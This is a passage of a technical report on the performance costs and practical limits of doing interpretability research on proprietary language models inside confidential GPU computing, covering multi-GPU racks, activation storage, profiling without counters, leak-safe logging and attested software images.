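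TDISP protects the connection between a device and its VM, so the data would still need separate encryption on its way to the other server. The developer would also have to trust the network card. If the card handled unencrypted weights or gradients, attestation would have to cover its firmware.

As of June 2026, the hardware and driver support needed for direct transfers was not shipping for the system that Asad and Grunseid tested, which had Intel Xeon 6 processors, B200 GPUs and driver 595. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA do not appear to have published a combination of processor, GPU and network card that currently supports direct transfers in a confidential VM. A processor with TDX Connect or SEV-TIO is not enough, because the GPU's driver also has to use it. Until a cloud provider can demonstrate a direct transfer, a team should plan for the slower route.

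### Racks with 72 GPUs

Another way to avoid the slow route is to connect more GPUs through NVLink. NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72 rack joins 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs, as many as nine ordinary servers contain, and has 36 Grace processors, according to *Secure AI*, a product page from the server maker Supermicro. The same GPUs have 288 GB of memory each in B300 servers, so a rack would have about 20.7 TB. The 744-billion-parameter training job would fit in one rack, with almost 9 TB left for activations. Training the two-trillion-parameter model would need two racks.

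It is unclear what the Grace Blackwell racks, the GB200 and GB300, support in CC mode. Supermicro advertises confidential VMs and confidential containers for both its B300 servers and its GB300 racks. A reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10* said that the small GB10 was the only Grace Blackwell chip without confidential computing. This suggests that the larger chips can support it, but not that the software is ready.

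NVIDIA's compatibility list for confidential containers, *Supported Platforms*, is narrower. It includes the H100, H200, B200 and RTX Pro 6000, and a draft version adds the B300. Neither version includes the GB200, the GB300 or any Rubin system. The CPUs on the list all come from Intel and AMD, which may explain the gap. Grace, an Arm-based CPU, has neither TDX nor SEV-SNP.

In October 2026, NVIDIA extended its confidential computing support to Grace Blackwell NVL72 racks. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a Chinese news report, also reports that Google Cloud is extending support to its A4X Max instances, which use GB300 racks. These are already in commercial use, and in April NVIDIA named OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab as customers.

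A4X Max is probably the closest thing to a confidential rack that an outside team could rent. However, support for confidential computing on the rack does not necessarily mean all 72 GPUs can work inside one protected environment. VentureBeat and StorageReview both call the newer Vera Rubin NVL72 the first platform with rack-wide confidential computing, which suggests the GB300 rack in A4X Max offers less. Before renting one, a team should ask how many GPUs can share a model confidentially and whether CC mode encrypts the traffic between them.

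NVIDIA describes the Rubin rack as a single security domain covering its 72 GPUs, its 36 Vera processors and the links between the chips. If this works as described, a team could fully fine-tune a very large model without sending data through the bounce buffers between servers. NVIDIA promises nearly the same performance as without encryption, but there seem to be no published measurements. The loss of multicast and the slower kernel submissions on multi-GPU Blackwell systems could both be worse with 72 GPUs, so Rubin needs its own tests.

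Patrizio (2026) reported in *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services* on 1 October that CoreWeave had made Vera Rubin NVL72 available in its cloud. But no cloud appears to advertise the rack-wide confidential mode. Sina lists CoreWeave and Microsoft Azure among the providers that support NVIDIA's confidential computing, but this does not show that a customer can turn it on for a whole Rubin rack.

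CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* describes a more conventional Rubin system, the HGX Rubin NVL8, which connects eight GPUs in a server with x86 processors, the type Intel and AMD make. NVIDIA's October expansion also covers it. Research software written for a B300 server would probably need fewer changes on this system than on an Arm-based rack. But each server has only eight GPUs, so a large training run would again have to span multiple servers.

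### Confidential Bare Metal

On 21 October 2026, NVIDIA announced Confidential Bare Metal, for developers who want to run frontier models on servers they do not own. On a bare-metal server, one customer gets the whole machine and runs software on it without the cloud provider's hypervisor. Sina reports that the developer manages its own software, while hardware isolation, attestation and access controls protect the model and its data. NVIDIA says this leaves the infrastructure provider outside the trusted boundary.

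Large AI developers often prefer bare metal. Lambda, a cloud provider, says that frontier labs want predictable hardware behaviour and direct control of the firmware, which virtual machines cannot guarantee. Its largest AI customers also run their own cloud software and want rented machines to fit into it. Confidential Bare Metal might therefore suit these developers better than a confidential VM. It could also explain how NVIDIA can support racks with Grace processors, although NVIDIA has not confirmed this.

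Confidential VMs and confidential containers remain available. Confidential containers give each pod (a small group of containers that run together) its own protected environment. NVIDIA's compatibility list requires all the GPUs on a server to be assigned to one VM in this mode. Two teams therefore could not divide a server between them, although they could with the partitions that Yin and Wang tested.

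Cohere, a Canadian AI company, plans to add Confidential Bare Metal to Model Vault, its service for running models for a single customer. Model Vault already uses confidential computing to keep customers' data private from Cohere and the cloud provider, according to *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see enterprise customers' data* (Kerner, 2026). Cohere also intends to publish the full serving software so that independent auditors can check that it does not log or leak data. The same approach could help outside researchers, who would otherwise have to take the developer's word for what its software does with their prompts.

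NVIDIA does not appear to have published hardware requirements or a release date for Confidential Bare Metal. It promotes the mode on its product page, but the newest entry in its *Confidential Compute* list of technical posts is dated 22 September, a month before the announcement.

Without those details, performance is hard to predict. A bare-metal system might protect its memory differently and avoid bounce buffers, or it might need similar ones. Removing the hypervisor should save a little time, but whether GPUDirect RDMA works matters much more for training on several servers.

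Confidential Bare Metal also protects the developer better than it protects a visiting research team. The developer controls all the software on the machine, so it could read the team's prompts and code unless another layer of protection stopped it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a more balanced arrangement, in which both sides check the enclave's software before sending anything in, and the side that starts the enclave gains no special power except to turn it off. The pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, on cloud machines with one H100 each. To do the same with a model that fills several servers, both sides would have to check every server and the connections between them.

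## Memory and storage for recorded activations

During ordinary inference, a GPU overwrites each layer's activations soon after the next layer has used them, and keeps only the KV cache. Interpretability researchers want to keep the activations, often for many layers and millions of tokens. A server with plenty of room for a model's weights can therefore run out of memory, and then disk space, when a team records activations.

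### How much data a token produces

The size of a recording is a simple product:

tokens × layers × width × bytes per number

The technical report *GLM-5* (2026) lists 78 main layers and a width of 6,144 numbers per activation for the predecessor of GLM-5.1, the model used in the hook test. Recording just one activation vector per layer in BF16 therefore takes 78 × 6,144 × 2 = 958,464 bytes per token, or about 0.96 MB, and about 960 TB for a billion tokens. GLM-5 compresses its keys and values to 512 numbers per layer, so the main part of its KV cache takes up about a twelfth as much space as these activations.

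For *Gemma Scope* (2024), Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained more than 400 sparse autoencoders on Google's Gemma 2 models, using 4 to 16 billion tokens for each, and saved about 20 PiB (22.5 PB) of activations. At four bytes per number, the activations for 8 billion tokens from a single location in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model took up about 100 TiB. Its successor, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), covers models with up to 27 billion parameters and required about 110 PB of storage, according to its announcement. Moving that much data over one encrypted channel at 10 GB/s would take about four months.

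Activations grow much more slowly than weights. GLM-5 has about 28 times as many parameters as the largest Gemma 3 model but produces only about 1.4 times as many activation values per token.

### What has to fit on the GPUs

With FP8 weights, GLM-5 leaves about 384 GB free on eight H200s. That would hold activations from all 78 layers for about 400,000 tokens, or 50 prompts of 8,000 tokens, if the KV cache needed no space.

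Computing gradients adds to the memory needed. For a backward pass over one 8,000-token prompt, the GPUs must keep at least the output of every layer, which takes 7.7 GB. They also need the values computed inside each layer, which can take several times more. Training software can save memory by discarding those inner values and recomputing them during the backward pass, which adds roughly the computation of one more forward pass.

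A sparse autoencoder is a second model that needs its own memory. One with 65,536 features for a single GLM-5 layer would have about 805 million parameters. Training it with Adam takes 16 bytes per parameter, or about 13 GB. Training one for every layer at once would take about 1 TB, which would fit on eight B300s alongside the FP8 model but not the BF16 version.

Autoencoders that span several layers are far larger than single-layer ones because their parameter count grows with the square of the number of layers (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, *Gemma Scope 2*, 2025). In *CLT-Forge* (2026), Draye, Palit and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder, a network that imitates part of each layer's computation and lets features from one layer contribute to later layers. They used 65,536 features per layer on a model with 1 billion parameters and 16 layers. The same design for GLM-5 would have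 about 1.3 trillion parameters, more than GLM-5 itself, and training it would take about 20 TB of memory.

CC mode takes up a fixed 700 MB on a B200, which hardly matters here because it equals the activations of about 730 GLM-5 tokens. Asad and Grunseid explain that the driver uses this memory for some of its own data, which it moves into protected memory. The overhead can still slightly affect comparisons, because serving programs size the KV cache as a fraction of free memory.

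### Into the confidential VM's memory

Activations that leave the GPU have to cross the encrypted path. Moving the 960 TB would take about 27 hours over one encrypted channel at 10 GB/s, compared with about 5 hours over an ordinary connection at 55 GB/s.

A team can shorten the export by using more than one channel. On a B300, several processes together copied about 40 GB/s from one GPU, which would bring the time below 7 hours. Splitting the export across eight GPUs should also help. With tensor parallelism, every GPU has the complete activation after each layer's last all-reduce, so each could send an eighth of the data. At 10 GB/s per GPU, the export would take 3.3 hours, but nobody appears to have measured eight GPUs exporting at once.

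Computing the activations also takes time. GLM-5 uses 40 billion parameters per token, which means about 80 billion arithmetic operations. Eight B300s running at 40% of the matrix-multiplication speed that Yin and Wang measured would process a billion tokens in about 4.4 hours, not counting attention or the slowdown from hooks. The GPUs would spend most of their time waiting for the export if it used one channel, but an export using eight channels might keep up.

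The B300 server that Yin and Wang used had 3,072 GB of memory. Even if the VM could use all of it, that would hold activations for about 3.2 million tokens, and a single channel would fill it in about five minutes.

Encrypting the VM's memory adds little overhead by itself. In *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026), an arithmetic test took 0.77% longer in an AMD SEV-SNP VM than in an ordinary one. That test did almost no input or output, so it is a weak guide to the overhead of moving terabytes of data. The earlier tests of language models on Intel processors, where TDX added much more overhead, are probably a better guide.

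Allocating memory may also cause delays, because a confidential VM has to accept each page of memory from the host before first using it. There seem to be no published measurements of this delay for VMs with terabytes of memory. A team can limit the risk of delays during an experiment by allocating its buffers once beforehand and reusing them.

Start-up times for such large machines are also hard to find, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure them. *Towards Trust Proof for Secure Confidential Virtual Machines* (2024) reports total boot times of 21 to 46 seconds across three setups with AMD's SEV. Most of the difference came from the firmware stage, which is slow when it has to decrypt the disk image. A VM with eight GPUs would probably take longer. Attesting the VM is much quicker. In *CVM-Store*, Sommer, Misono and colleagues (2026) measured 188 milliseconds on an AMD server without a GPU.

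### Onto encrypted disk

Confidential VMs protect data in memory but not on disk, so they have to encrypt whatever they store there. LUKS is the standard disk encryption on Linux. Sommer and colleagues tested how fast a VM could read from an NVMe drive, a fast type of solid-state disk, with several kinds of protection.

| Protection | Ordinary VM | Confidential VM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.41 GB/s | 6.56 GB/s |
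| LUKS with AES-XTS | 10.33 GB/s | 4.10 GB/s |
| LUKS with AES-XTS and an integrity check | 5.94 GB/s | 4.11 GB/s |
| LUKS with AEGIS-128 | 8.14 GB/s | 5.07 GB/s |

Even without disk encryption, the confidential VM read at half the normal speed. Passing data through the bounce buffer adds at least two copies. The loss depends on the test, and elsewhere in the paper confidential reads reached up to 77% of an ordinary VM's speed. AEGIS-128, a newer cipher, looks like the best encrypted option because it was 24% faster than AES-XTS and can also detect tampering.

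Activations from all layers for a billion tokens would take up 960 TB, far more than a single server could store. The largest drive in Yin and Wang's B300 server holds 7.6 TB, enough for about 8 million tokens, so a billion tokens would need about 126 such drives. Reading the 960 TB once at 4.10 GB/s would take 65 hours.

Better storage software recovers most of the lost speed. CVM-Store, built by Sommer and colleagues, bypasses the operating system's disk driver and encrypts one piece of data while the drive transfers another. With it, a single thread read large files at up to 13.3 GiB/s, or 99% of the drive's speed. Their test took 70 to 76% longer when encryption and transfer ran one after the other. An ordinary file system reached only 30% of the drive's speed with one thread, but 11.2 GiB/s with eight threads and smaller files, so reading with more threads is an easy first step.

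The drive itself limits write speed. CVM-Store and the ordinary file system both saved a 105 GB training checkpoint at about 6.5 GB/s. One encrypted GPU channel delivers data faster than that, so a team that exports activations continuously needs at least two drives per channel.

The order of reads also matters, because autoencoders train better on activations in random order. A GLM-5 activation is only about 12 KB, so fetching activations one at a time in random order means many small reads. In *Policy-Compliant Cloud Storage Systems* (2026), random 4 KB reads in both ordinary and confidential VMs ran at 27% of their speed without virtualisation. Lieberum and colleagues avoided small random reads by shuffling about a million activations at a time and storing them in files of 10 to 20 GiB.

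Larger collections would have to go to network storage. *Policy-Compliant Cloud Storage Systems* also reports 12 to 14 gigabits per second for large network transfers in VMs with standard settings. With vhost, which lets the host's kernel handle the VM's network traffic, the confidential VM reached 102 gigabits per second. Transferring 960 TB would take about a week with standard settings and 21 hours with vhost, so it is worth asking the cloud provider whether it uses vhost.

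### Moving the KV cache off the GPU

Teams can make room for activations by moving other data off the GPU. Serving programs can copy the KV cache of an earlier prompt to the VM's memory and restore it when the same text recurs, which avoids a second prefill. In the B300 test described earlier, Yin and Wang used a small Qwen model and restored 1.1 GiB per request. CC mode raised the time to first token by 131%, compared with 43% on the RTX Pro 6000. Synchronous scheduling recovered nearly all of the loss on the B300.

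The recovery on the B300 is better than expected from the bandwidth. At the single-context rates, copying 1.1 GiB to the GPU should take about 105 milliseconds in CC mode and 21 without it, a difference of about 84 milliseconds. With synchronous scheduling, the remaining difference was only 8 milliseconds. These figures come from single runs, so a team should expect a somewhat larger delay.

Storing less also helps. Yin and Wang found that vLLM, with its default settings, copied far more to the VM's memory than it restored. When they changed it to save only blocks of text that had appeared at least twice, the amount saved fell from 2.3 GiB to 2.3 MB. On the RTX Pro 6000 in CC mode, the time to first token fell from 1,615 to 544 milliseconds.

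Asad and Grunseid advise against offloading the KV cache in CC mode, though they did not test it. With both changes, offloading still looks reasonable for a team that reuses the same long documents many times.

### Ways to move less data

Most studies do not need every activation. The table shows how much data would leave the GPUs for a billion GLM-5 tokens, and how long one channel would take at 10 GB/s:

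| What leaves the GPUs | Data | Time |
|---|---|---|
| All 78 layers in BF16 | 958 TB | 27 hours |
| All 78 layers in 8-bit numbers | 479 TB | 13 hours |
| 32 autoencoder features per layer | 15 TB | 25 minutes |
| One layer in BF16 | 12.3 TB | 20 minutes |
| One probe score per layer | 0.16 TB | 16 seconds |

**Analysis on the GPU.** A probe reduces each activation to a single score. A trained autoencoder can reduce it to a short list of active features, here using six bytes for each feature's index and strength. The team then cannot apply a new method to the original activations, and it loses whatever the autoencoder failed to capture, which can be a lot. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) trained autoencoders with 32 active features on one layer of Llama-3.1 8B, and the best one explained 72% of the variation in the activations.

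A team can also train an autoencoder on the GPU without storing a full dataset of activations. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) generates activations from its base model, Qwen3-8B, as they are needed during training. The software keeps at most 512 random tokens from each text, mixes them in a buffer of 163,840 tokens, and refills the buffer as training uses them up. With two vectors per layer in BF16, that buffer would take about 97 GB, while storing activations for all 3.2 billion training tokens would take about 1.9 PB. For GLM-5, a buffer of the same length would take about 314 GB, which a B300 server could hold alongside the model's weights. This method suits a team that knows which autoencoder it wants, because each new attempt requires running the base model again.

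Recording activations from fewer layers or tokens saves memory and storage, but it limits what a team can study. A team that records only one layer cannot trace how information develops through the model. Sampling tokens at random breaks up the text, so the team can no longer study how the model carries information from one word to a later one.

A modest sample of activations is often enough to train an autoencoder. Koriagin and colleagues fixed training at 1.28 billion tokens and repeated a smaller set of activations. An autoencoder with about 16,000 features needed only 20 to 40 million different activations to come close to its best quality, while one with 128,000 features needed 160 to 320 million. They describe the storage saving as 8 to 64 times, but for the largest autoencoder it was only 4 to 8 times.

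At GLM-5's width, 40 million activations from one layer would take about 0.5 TB, which would fit in the VM's memory. Koriagin and colleagues tested models with at most 8 billion parameters, so a much larger model may need more activations.

Repeating a sample cannot add features it lacks. If a feature appears once in 100 million tokens, a random sample of 40 million has about a 67% chance of missing it. Small samples are therefore a poor choice for finding backdoors or other rare behaviour. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares training on 5 to 50 million activations with training on 500 million. It also warns that autoencoders with similar performance may learn different features.

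**Compression.** Draye and colleagues rounded activations to 8-bit numbers, then compressed them with zstd, a general-purpose compression program. They report that this shrank the data by a factor of up to 3.6, with a reconstruction error of 12.5%. They also report that one dataset shrank from about 20 TB to around 4 TB, a factor of five, so the figures are approximate.

Compression shortens the encrypted transfer only if the GPU compresses the data before sending it. Rounding is easy to do on the GPU, but zstd usually runs on the CPU, after the transfer, where it would save only disk space. Rounded activations should be good enough for many probes, but they are risky for experiments that put a recorded activation back into the model, because the rounding error could change the result.

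Instead of storing activations, a team can rerun the model each time it needs them. Lieberum and colleagues decided against this for Gemma Scope, estimating that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days usually cost at most a tenth as much as recomputing them once. They added that limited disk space or slow disk access would favour recomputing. Both are more likely in a confidential VM. Training one autoencoder on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model required disk reads of more than 1 GiB/s.

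For GLM-5, whether it is faster to read saved activations or recompute them depends on the number of layers needed. Reading one layer's activations for a billion tokens from a LUKS disk at 4.10 GB/s would take about 50 minutes, while running the model on eight B300s would take an estimated 4.4 hours. Recomputing becomes faster at about six layers, although reading from disk may still be cheaper because it doesn't need all eight GPUs. Recomputing also requires continued access to the model, so a team with only a few days of access should save the layers it expects to need again.

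Some experiments need the model running even if its activations have been stored. McDougall and colleagues finished training some autoencoders by inserting the autoencoders' output into the base model and sending gradients back through it, which is impossible with stored activations alone.

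## Profiling, debugging and logging inside a confidential GPU

Many of the delays described so far produce no error message. If a background copy starts to block, or serving software falls back to a slower kernel, the program still gives correct results but takes longer. A researcher would normally use timers and profilers to find the cause, but CC mode disables or distorts several of them. Failed runs are also harder to investigate, because logs and memory dumps can contain the weights or prompts that both sides want to protect.

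### Which tools still work

GPU work runs separately from the program that submits it, so CUDA lets the program time that work by placing markers, called events, among its GPU operations. cudaEventElapsedTime gives the time between two events. For more detail, NVIDIA's Nsight Systems profiler draws a timeline of CPU and GPU activity, and its Nsight Compute profiler examines single kernels using performance counters, which record hardware activity such as memory reads.

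| Tool | Status in CC mode | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA event timing | Inaccurate, sometimes negative | GPU's global timer, wall-clock time |
| Nsight Systems | Processor side only | Labels in the code, system-call tracing |
| Nsight Compute | Unsupported | Profiling a stand-in model with CC mode off |
| cuda-gdb, the GPU debugger | Unsupported in 2024 | Debugging a stand-in model with CC mode off |
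| GPU crash dumps | Supported in 2024 | Error codes, if the dump is too sensitive |
| Program logs | Work normally | None needed |

Asad and Grunseid got negative times from CUDA events on a B200 and describe the restriction on event timing as deliberate. NVIDIA's documentation is less clear about whether the restriction is permanent. In August 2025, NVIDIA listed the event timing function as unsupported but added that a later release might enable it. That November, NVIDIA called the function's results inaccurate in its operations guide and recommended against using it. PyTorch's event timer relies on the same function, so an existing benchmark script may print wrong numbers in CC mode without an error.

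Nsight Systems started on the B200, but its GPU tracing turned off automatically. Tracing through CUPTI, the NVIDIA library that many profilers, including PyTorch's, use to collect GPU data, also turned off. The resulting timeline shows what the CPU did but not which kernels the GPU ran.

NVIDIA (2024) listed CUDA tracing and CUPTI as supported in its February 2024 release notes for the H100, possibly referring to the developer-tools mode described below. But the August 2025 notes say that Nsight can't be used under Protected PCIe, and NVIDIA's *Known Issues* page for Nsight Compute rules out profiling in any confidential computing mode. NVIDIA's announcement of Nsight Systems 2025.2.1 mentions improved support for confidential computing, so the current version is worth trying.

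### Why NVIDIA restricts timers and counters

Someone who cannot read a GPU's memory may still learn something about the data from how long operations take. In a mixture-of-experts model, detailed timings could show how many tokens each expert received, which gives a clue about the text. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that CC mode disables the performance counters to prevent this kind of side-channel leak. Even on ordinary GPUs, NVIDIA restricts the counters to administrators by default.

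A kernel trace can also reveal a model's architecture, since it shows the number of operations in a pass and often their sizes. Developers of proprietary models may want to keep the architecture secret, so they could refuse to release a trace even if the profiler worked.

CC mode disables performance counters for the whole GPU, including for approved research code that can already read activations directly. Giving that code access to the counters would probably add little risk.

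The cloud provider's technicians cannot supply the missing diagnostic information either. They normally diagnose servers through a separate management processor, but in CC mode that processor receives only basic information about the GPU's health. CC mode also disables JTAG, a common hardware debugging interface.

### Choosing kernels from bad timings

Unreliable timers can also slow the model down. A GPU library often has several kernels for the same matrix multiplication, and the fastest one depends on the matrix sizes. An autotuner runs each kernel, measures its time and keeps the fastest. If it uses CUDA events in CC mode, it will choose a kernel with a negative time over any kernel with a correct time, even if the chosen kernel is slower.

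The results would still be correct, so the team might never notice. But the slower kernel would look like encryption overhead in any comparison with an ordinary GPU. If the autotuner chose a different kernel on the next run, activations could also change slightly, because kernels may add numbers in a different order and so round them differently.

Asad and Grunseid changed SGLang's autotuner to use the GPU's global timer instead. They do not report how much speed this recovered on its own. Another option is to run the autotuner with CC mode off on the same type of GPU and reuse its choices, if the software can save them. This should work for kernels that run on one GPU, since arithmetic takes almost the same time in both modes. Kernels that exchange data between GPUs need to be tested separately.

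### Developer-tools mode

Besides on and off, confidential GPUs have a third setting, devtools, which makes the performance counters available again. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that encryption and bounce buffers stay active in this mode. In the conference talk *Hopper Confidential Computing*, NVIDIA and Microsoft employees Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud (2023) instead say that the protections are off but the driver follows the same paths as in CC mode.

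Both descriptions can be true if the driver still encrypts and stages data but the GPU no longer blocks outside access. The mode would then reproduce many of CC mode's delays without its security. A developer should assume that the mode does not protect the weights.

Timings from devtools mode may also differ from those in full CC mode. Yang and colleagues used devtools mode for their H100 measurements, including the kernel-launch times given earlier. Asad and Grunseid warn that the GPU debug mode they used for tracing adds its own overhead. Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of devtools and full CC mode.

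The GPU's attestation report records which of the three modes is active, and a GPU in devtools mode fails attestation. A developer's key-management service that checks this report will therefore not release the weights to a GPU in that mode.

In full CC mode, the driver accepts no work until someone marks the GPU as ready, normally after attestation. In devtools mode, the GPU is already marked as ready, so a program that skips attestation would run normally on an unprotected GPU. The developer should rely on its key service to keep the weights off such a GPU.

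A research team working inside a VM cannot turn on devtools mode by itself, because the change needs a privileged command on the host (Nertney, 2023, *Confidential Computing Deployment Guide*). The GPU must then reset, which erases its memory. A team renting from a cloud provider would need the provider's help both to enter the mode and to leave it before loading the real weights.

Devtools mode is therefore useful for a stand-in model, such as an open-weight model or one with the real model's layer sizes but random weights. A kernel's run time depends mainly on the size of its matrices, so random weights should give realistic timings for a dense model. The timings are less reliable for a mixture-of-experts model, because the weights determine how evenly tokens spread across the experts.

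If the team suspects that a kernel's own code is slow, they can profile the stand-in with CC mode off and use every tool. Devtools mode is more useful for delays between the CPU and the GPU, which may not appear with CC mode off. For a model split over eight H200s, turning CC mode off is probably the only practical choice, since Protected PCIe does not support Nsight.

### Measuring without a GPU profiler

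The simplest substitute is to time the model with the CPU's clock. The program records the time, runs the model, waits for the GPU to finish and records the time again. The wait is essential because the CPU can submit work long before the GPU completes it. The waiting instruction adds almost no overhead in CC mode. Throughput is the number of passes divided by the total time, measured over a few hundred passes.

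Code on the GPU can time separate parts of a pass by reading a register called the global timer. A kernel reads it at the start and end and stores both values in GPU memory, and the program copies all the readings out after the run. If the team cannot edit a kernel, they can insert tiny kernels that only record the time.

These extra kernels are also slow to submit, at 15.7 microseconds each. In the 36-layer timing model described earlier, an eager pass took about 6.4 milliseconds in CC mode. A timing kernel after each of its 181 submissions would add at least 2.8 milliseconds. Using one per layer boundary, or 37 in total, would reduce this to about 0.6 milliseconds. Recording the timing kernels in a CUDA graph would avoid most of this overhead, but researchers who use hooks often cannot use graphs.

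Processor-side tools can identify many of the remaining problems:

- NVTX ranges are labels that a researcher puts around sections of code, such as a hook or a copy. They show how long the processor spent in each section, though not how long the GPU took to finish the work.
- A sampling profiler checks at regular intervals which function the processor is running. If it keeps finding the encryption library, for example, the program is probably moving too much data.
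- System-call tracing records a program's requests to the operating system. Asad and Grunseid used it to study the added delay per submission.

These tools suit CC mode because most of its single-GPU overhead comes from submissions and copies that the processor handles. They are much less useful for finding a slow operation inside a kernel.

An occasional long pause may come from key rotation, when the driver replaces its encryption keys. According to NVIDIA's CUPTI documentation, all traffic using the old key stops during rotation, and applications cannot see this directly. CUPTI 12.9 added timestamps for these pauses, but the timestamps may be unavailable in full CC mode if CUPTI tracing is off. A team should therefore record the time of every pass as well as the average, so that one long pause does not look like a general slowdown.

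### When 2% looked like 16%

Asad and Grunseid compared each confidential run with an ordinary run on the same server, GPUs and disks. Only the GPU's CC setting and the type of VM changed. They measured throughput and latency in runs without tracing, and used traced runs only to find where the time went.

One early run showed an overhead of 16% for a workload whose true overhead was 2%, because earlier programs had left the GPU in what the researchers call an indeterminate state. The GPU reported 100% utilisation and drew more power than normal, but produced fewer tokens. The researchers then started every measured run from a clean boot. A team that planned from the wrong figure would have rented roughly 15% more GPU time than it needed.

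The driver's coarse readings of utilisation and power still work in CC mode, and they can help distinguish this fault from a real slowdown. The table compares a slow run with a normal run of the same workload, using the explanations that Asad and Grunseid give:

| Utilisation | Power | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Higher | Stale state from earlier programs |
| Lower | Lower | GPU waiting for copies or submissions |
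| Higher, with patched software on several GPUs | Not reported | Encrypted traffic between GPUs |

The table is only a first guide. High utilisation can also mean the GPU is simply busy, and encryption may not explain all the lost time in the last row.

Rebooting before every experiment would waste time with a large model, because the VM would have to pass attestation and load all the weights again. Asad and Grunseid recommend the reboot for clean benchmarks, not for everyday use. A research team could instead run a short test with known throughput before each long experiment, and reboot only if the throughput has changed.

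### Logs and crash dumps as outputs

A crash dump is a copy of a program's memory at the moment it failed. Processor memory may contain prompts, activations and, if the crash happened during loading, decrypted weights. A full GPU dump can also include GPU memory. If four B200s share a 400-billion-parameter model in FP8, such a dump from one could contain about 100 GB of weights, a quarter of the model. CUDA can also write smaller dumps that leave out memory contents, and these are a safer default.

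Logs can also leak confidential data, because research code can print any number it can read. Even an ordinary error message may include part of a prompt or the size of a layer.

The host cannot read logs or dumps that the VM stores on an encrypted disk, but it can read anything the VM prints to its virtual serial console, because the hypervisor handles that connection. Nertney's setup instructions send the VM's startup messages to this console, which is convenient during installation. Before loading real weights, the team should make sure no program sends sensitive messages there.

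NVIDIA's reference architecture for running proprietary models on a customer's premises lets the customer decide what operational data the system may log or keep. The model's provider keeps control of the weights and source code but does not see the customer's inputs or outputs. This division works for fixed inference software, but it is not enough when the customer is a research team running its own code. A team with sole control of the logs could use them to copy out weights, while a provider able to read every log would see the team's prompts and methods.

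Limiting the size of the logs helps protect the weights. At 1 MB of logs per day, copying out 400 GB of weights would take about 1,100 years. But a single prompt or a description of the architecture would fit in a few kilobytes, so both sides would still need to agree on what the logs may contain.

### Investigating a failed run

Error codes from a fixed list are much safer to release than free text. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* lists a number, a cause and a suggested fix for each known failure. For example, code 19 means the software found no GPU, and code 20 means the request for an attestation report timed out. A developer and a research team could agree on similar codes for out-of-memory errors, invalid numbers in an activation and failed exchanges between GPUs. With 64 possible codes, each message could carry at most six bits of information.

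Technical support usually depends on users sharing details of the failure. In the NVIDIA forum thread *Is "CC mode = on" available?*, a user whose H800 did not work in CC mode posted part of the driver's log. The posted lines contain an internal error and no model data. A team working with a secret model would have to check such lines before sharing them, or reproduce the problem with a stand-in model.

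Some failures need help from whoever controls the VM. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* page lists a known problem in which GPU attestation fails because one measurement does not match. The fix is to stop the VM completely and start it again, because a reboot from inside the VM does not work. A research team without access to the cloud account could not stop and restart the VM alone.

A driver that shuts down between programs can cause a similar problem. In CC mode, the shutdown destroys the session keys, and the GPU cannot start a new session until it resets and erases its memory. NVIDIA's operations guide therefore recommends persistence mode, which keeps the driver loaded when no program is using the GPU.

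For a failure in the research code itself, the team and the developer could proceed in stages:

1. The enclave releases an error code and a few agreed figures, such as running time and memory use.
2. The team tries to reproduce the failure on a stand-in model with CC mode off, where it can use debuggers and read full logs.
3. If the failure occurs only with the real weights, both sides approve a small diagnostic program. It examines the full log inside the enclave and releases an answer to one specific question.

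The last step may be necessary to debug numerical errors. For example, an activation might exceed the range of FP8 with the real weights but not with random ones. The diagnostic program could report the first layer where this happened without releasing the activation. Each new question might need another program and another approval, so a bug that takes an afternoon to find on an ordinary GPU could take days.

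## Approved software images and research code that keeps changing

Attestation suits software that stays the same for weeks, but a researcher may edit an experiment dozens of times a day because each change depends on the last result. If every edit needs a new review, a team can spend far more time waiting for reviews than it loses to encryption.

The rules are strictest for the models that safety researchers may most want to study. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the research institute RAND recommends its top two security levels for models with dangerous capabilities. These levels call for confidential computing where available, with code specified, audited and signed in advance.

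### From source code to decrypted weights

A measurement is only a hash, so it can identify the software an enclave runs but not show what that software does. To connect the hash to source code that people can read, the parties need a reproducible build, which turns the same source into exactly the same file every time. Ordinary builds often fail at this because they include the build time or pick up a newer version of a library.

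One party builds and publishes the image, and the others rebuild it from source and compare the hashes. Trask and colleagues note that a party can have an auditor it trusts do the rebuilding, and that it takes only one rebuilder publishing a mismatch to expose a substituted image.

When the enclave starts, each layer of software, from the firmware up to the application, hashes the next one before handing over control. The attestation report contains these hashes, called measurements, and a nonce, a fresh number from the verifier that prevents anyone from reusing an old report. The key service releases the key that decrypts the weights only if every measurement matches its expected value.

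Some layers have no public source code to rebuild from. Trask and colleagues accept that users must trust Intel or AMD for the processor's firmware. The CUDA driver is also closed source, so the parties can confirm that they have the file NVIDIA published, but they cannot check what it does.

The Gemini pilot ran on Confidential Space, Google Cloud's system for running containers (packaged programs with their libraries) in an enclave. The system's source is open, but outsiders cannot reproduce individual builds because the build process uses private signing keys. Google also signed and verified the attestation report, even though it owned the model. The evaluators therefore had to trust Google more than the design intends.

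Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, and Anthropic treat the build environment as a main component of the system, because an attacker who controls it can add malicious code to the enclave. Auditing the source is not enough if one party controls the build, since that party could add code that the source does not contain. Where a reproducible build is impossible, the two companies suggest comparing the compiled program with its source through binary-analysis tools, or using an image that an outside project has already built and checked.

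They also recommend keeping third-party content to a minimum, ideally by starting from an empty container image and adding only the libraries the program needs. This is hard for a research team to do, because an interpretability image needs Python, PyTorch, a serving program, a hook library and all their dependencies, and each new package adds code that someone has to check.

### What a one-line change requires

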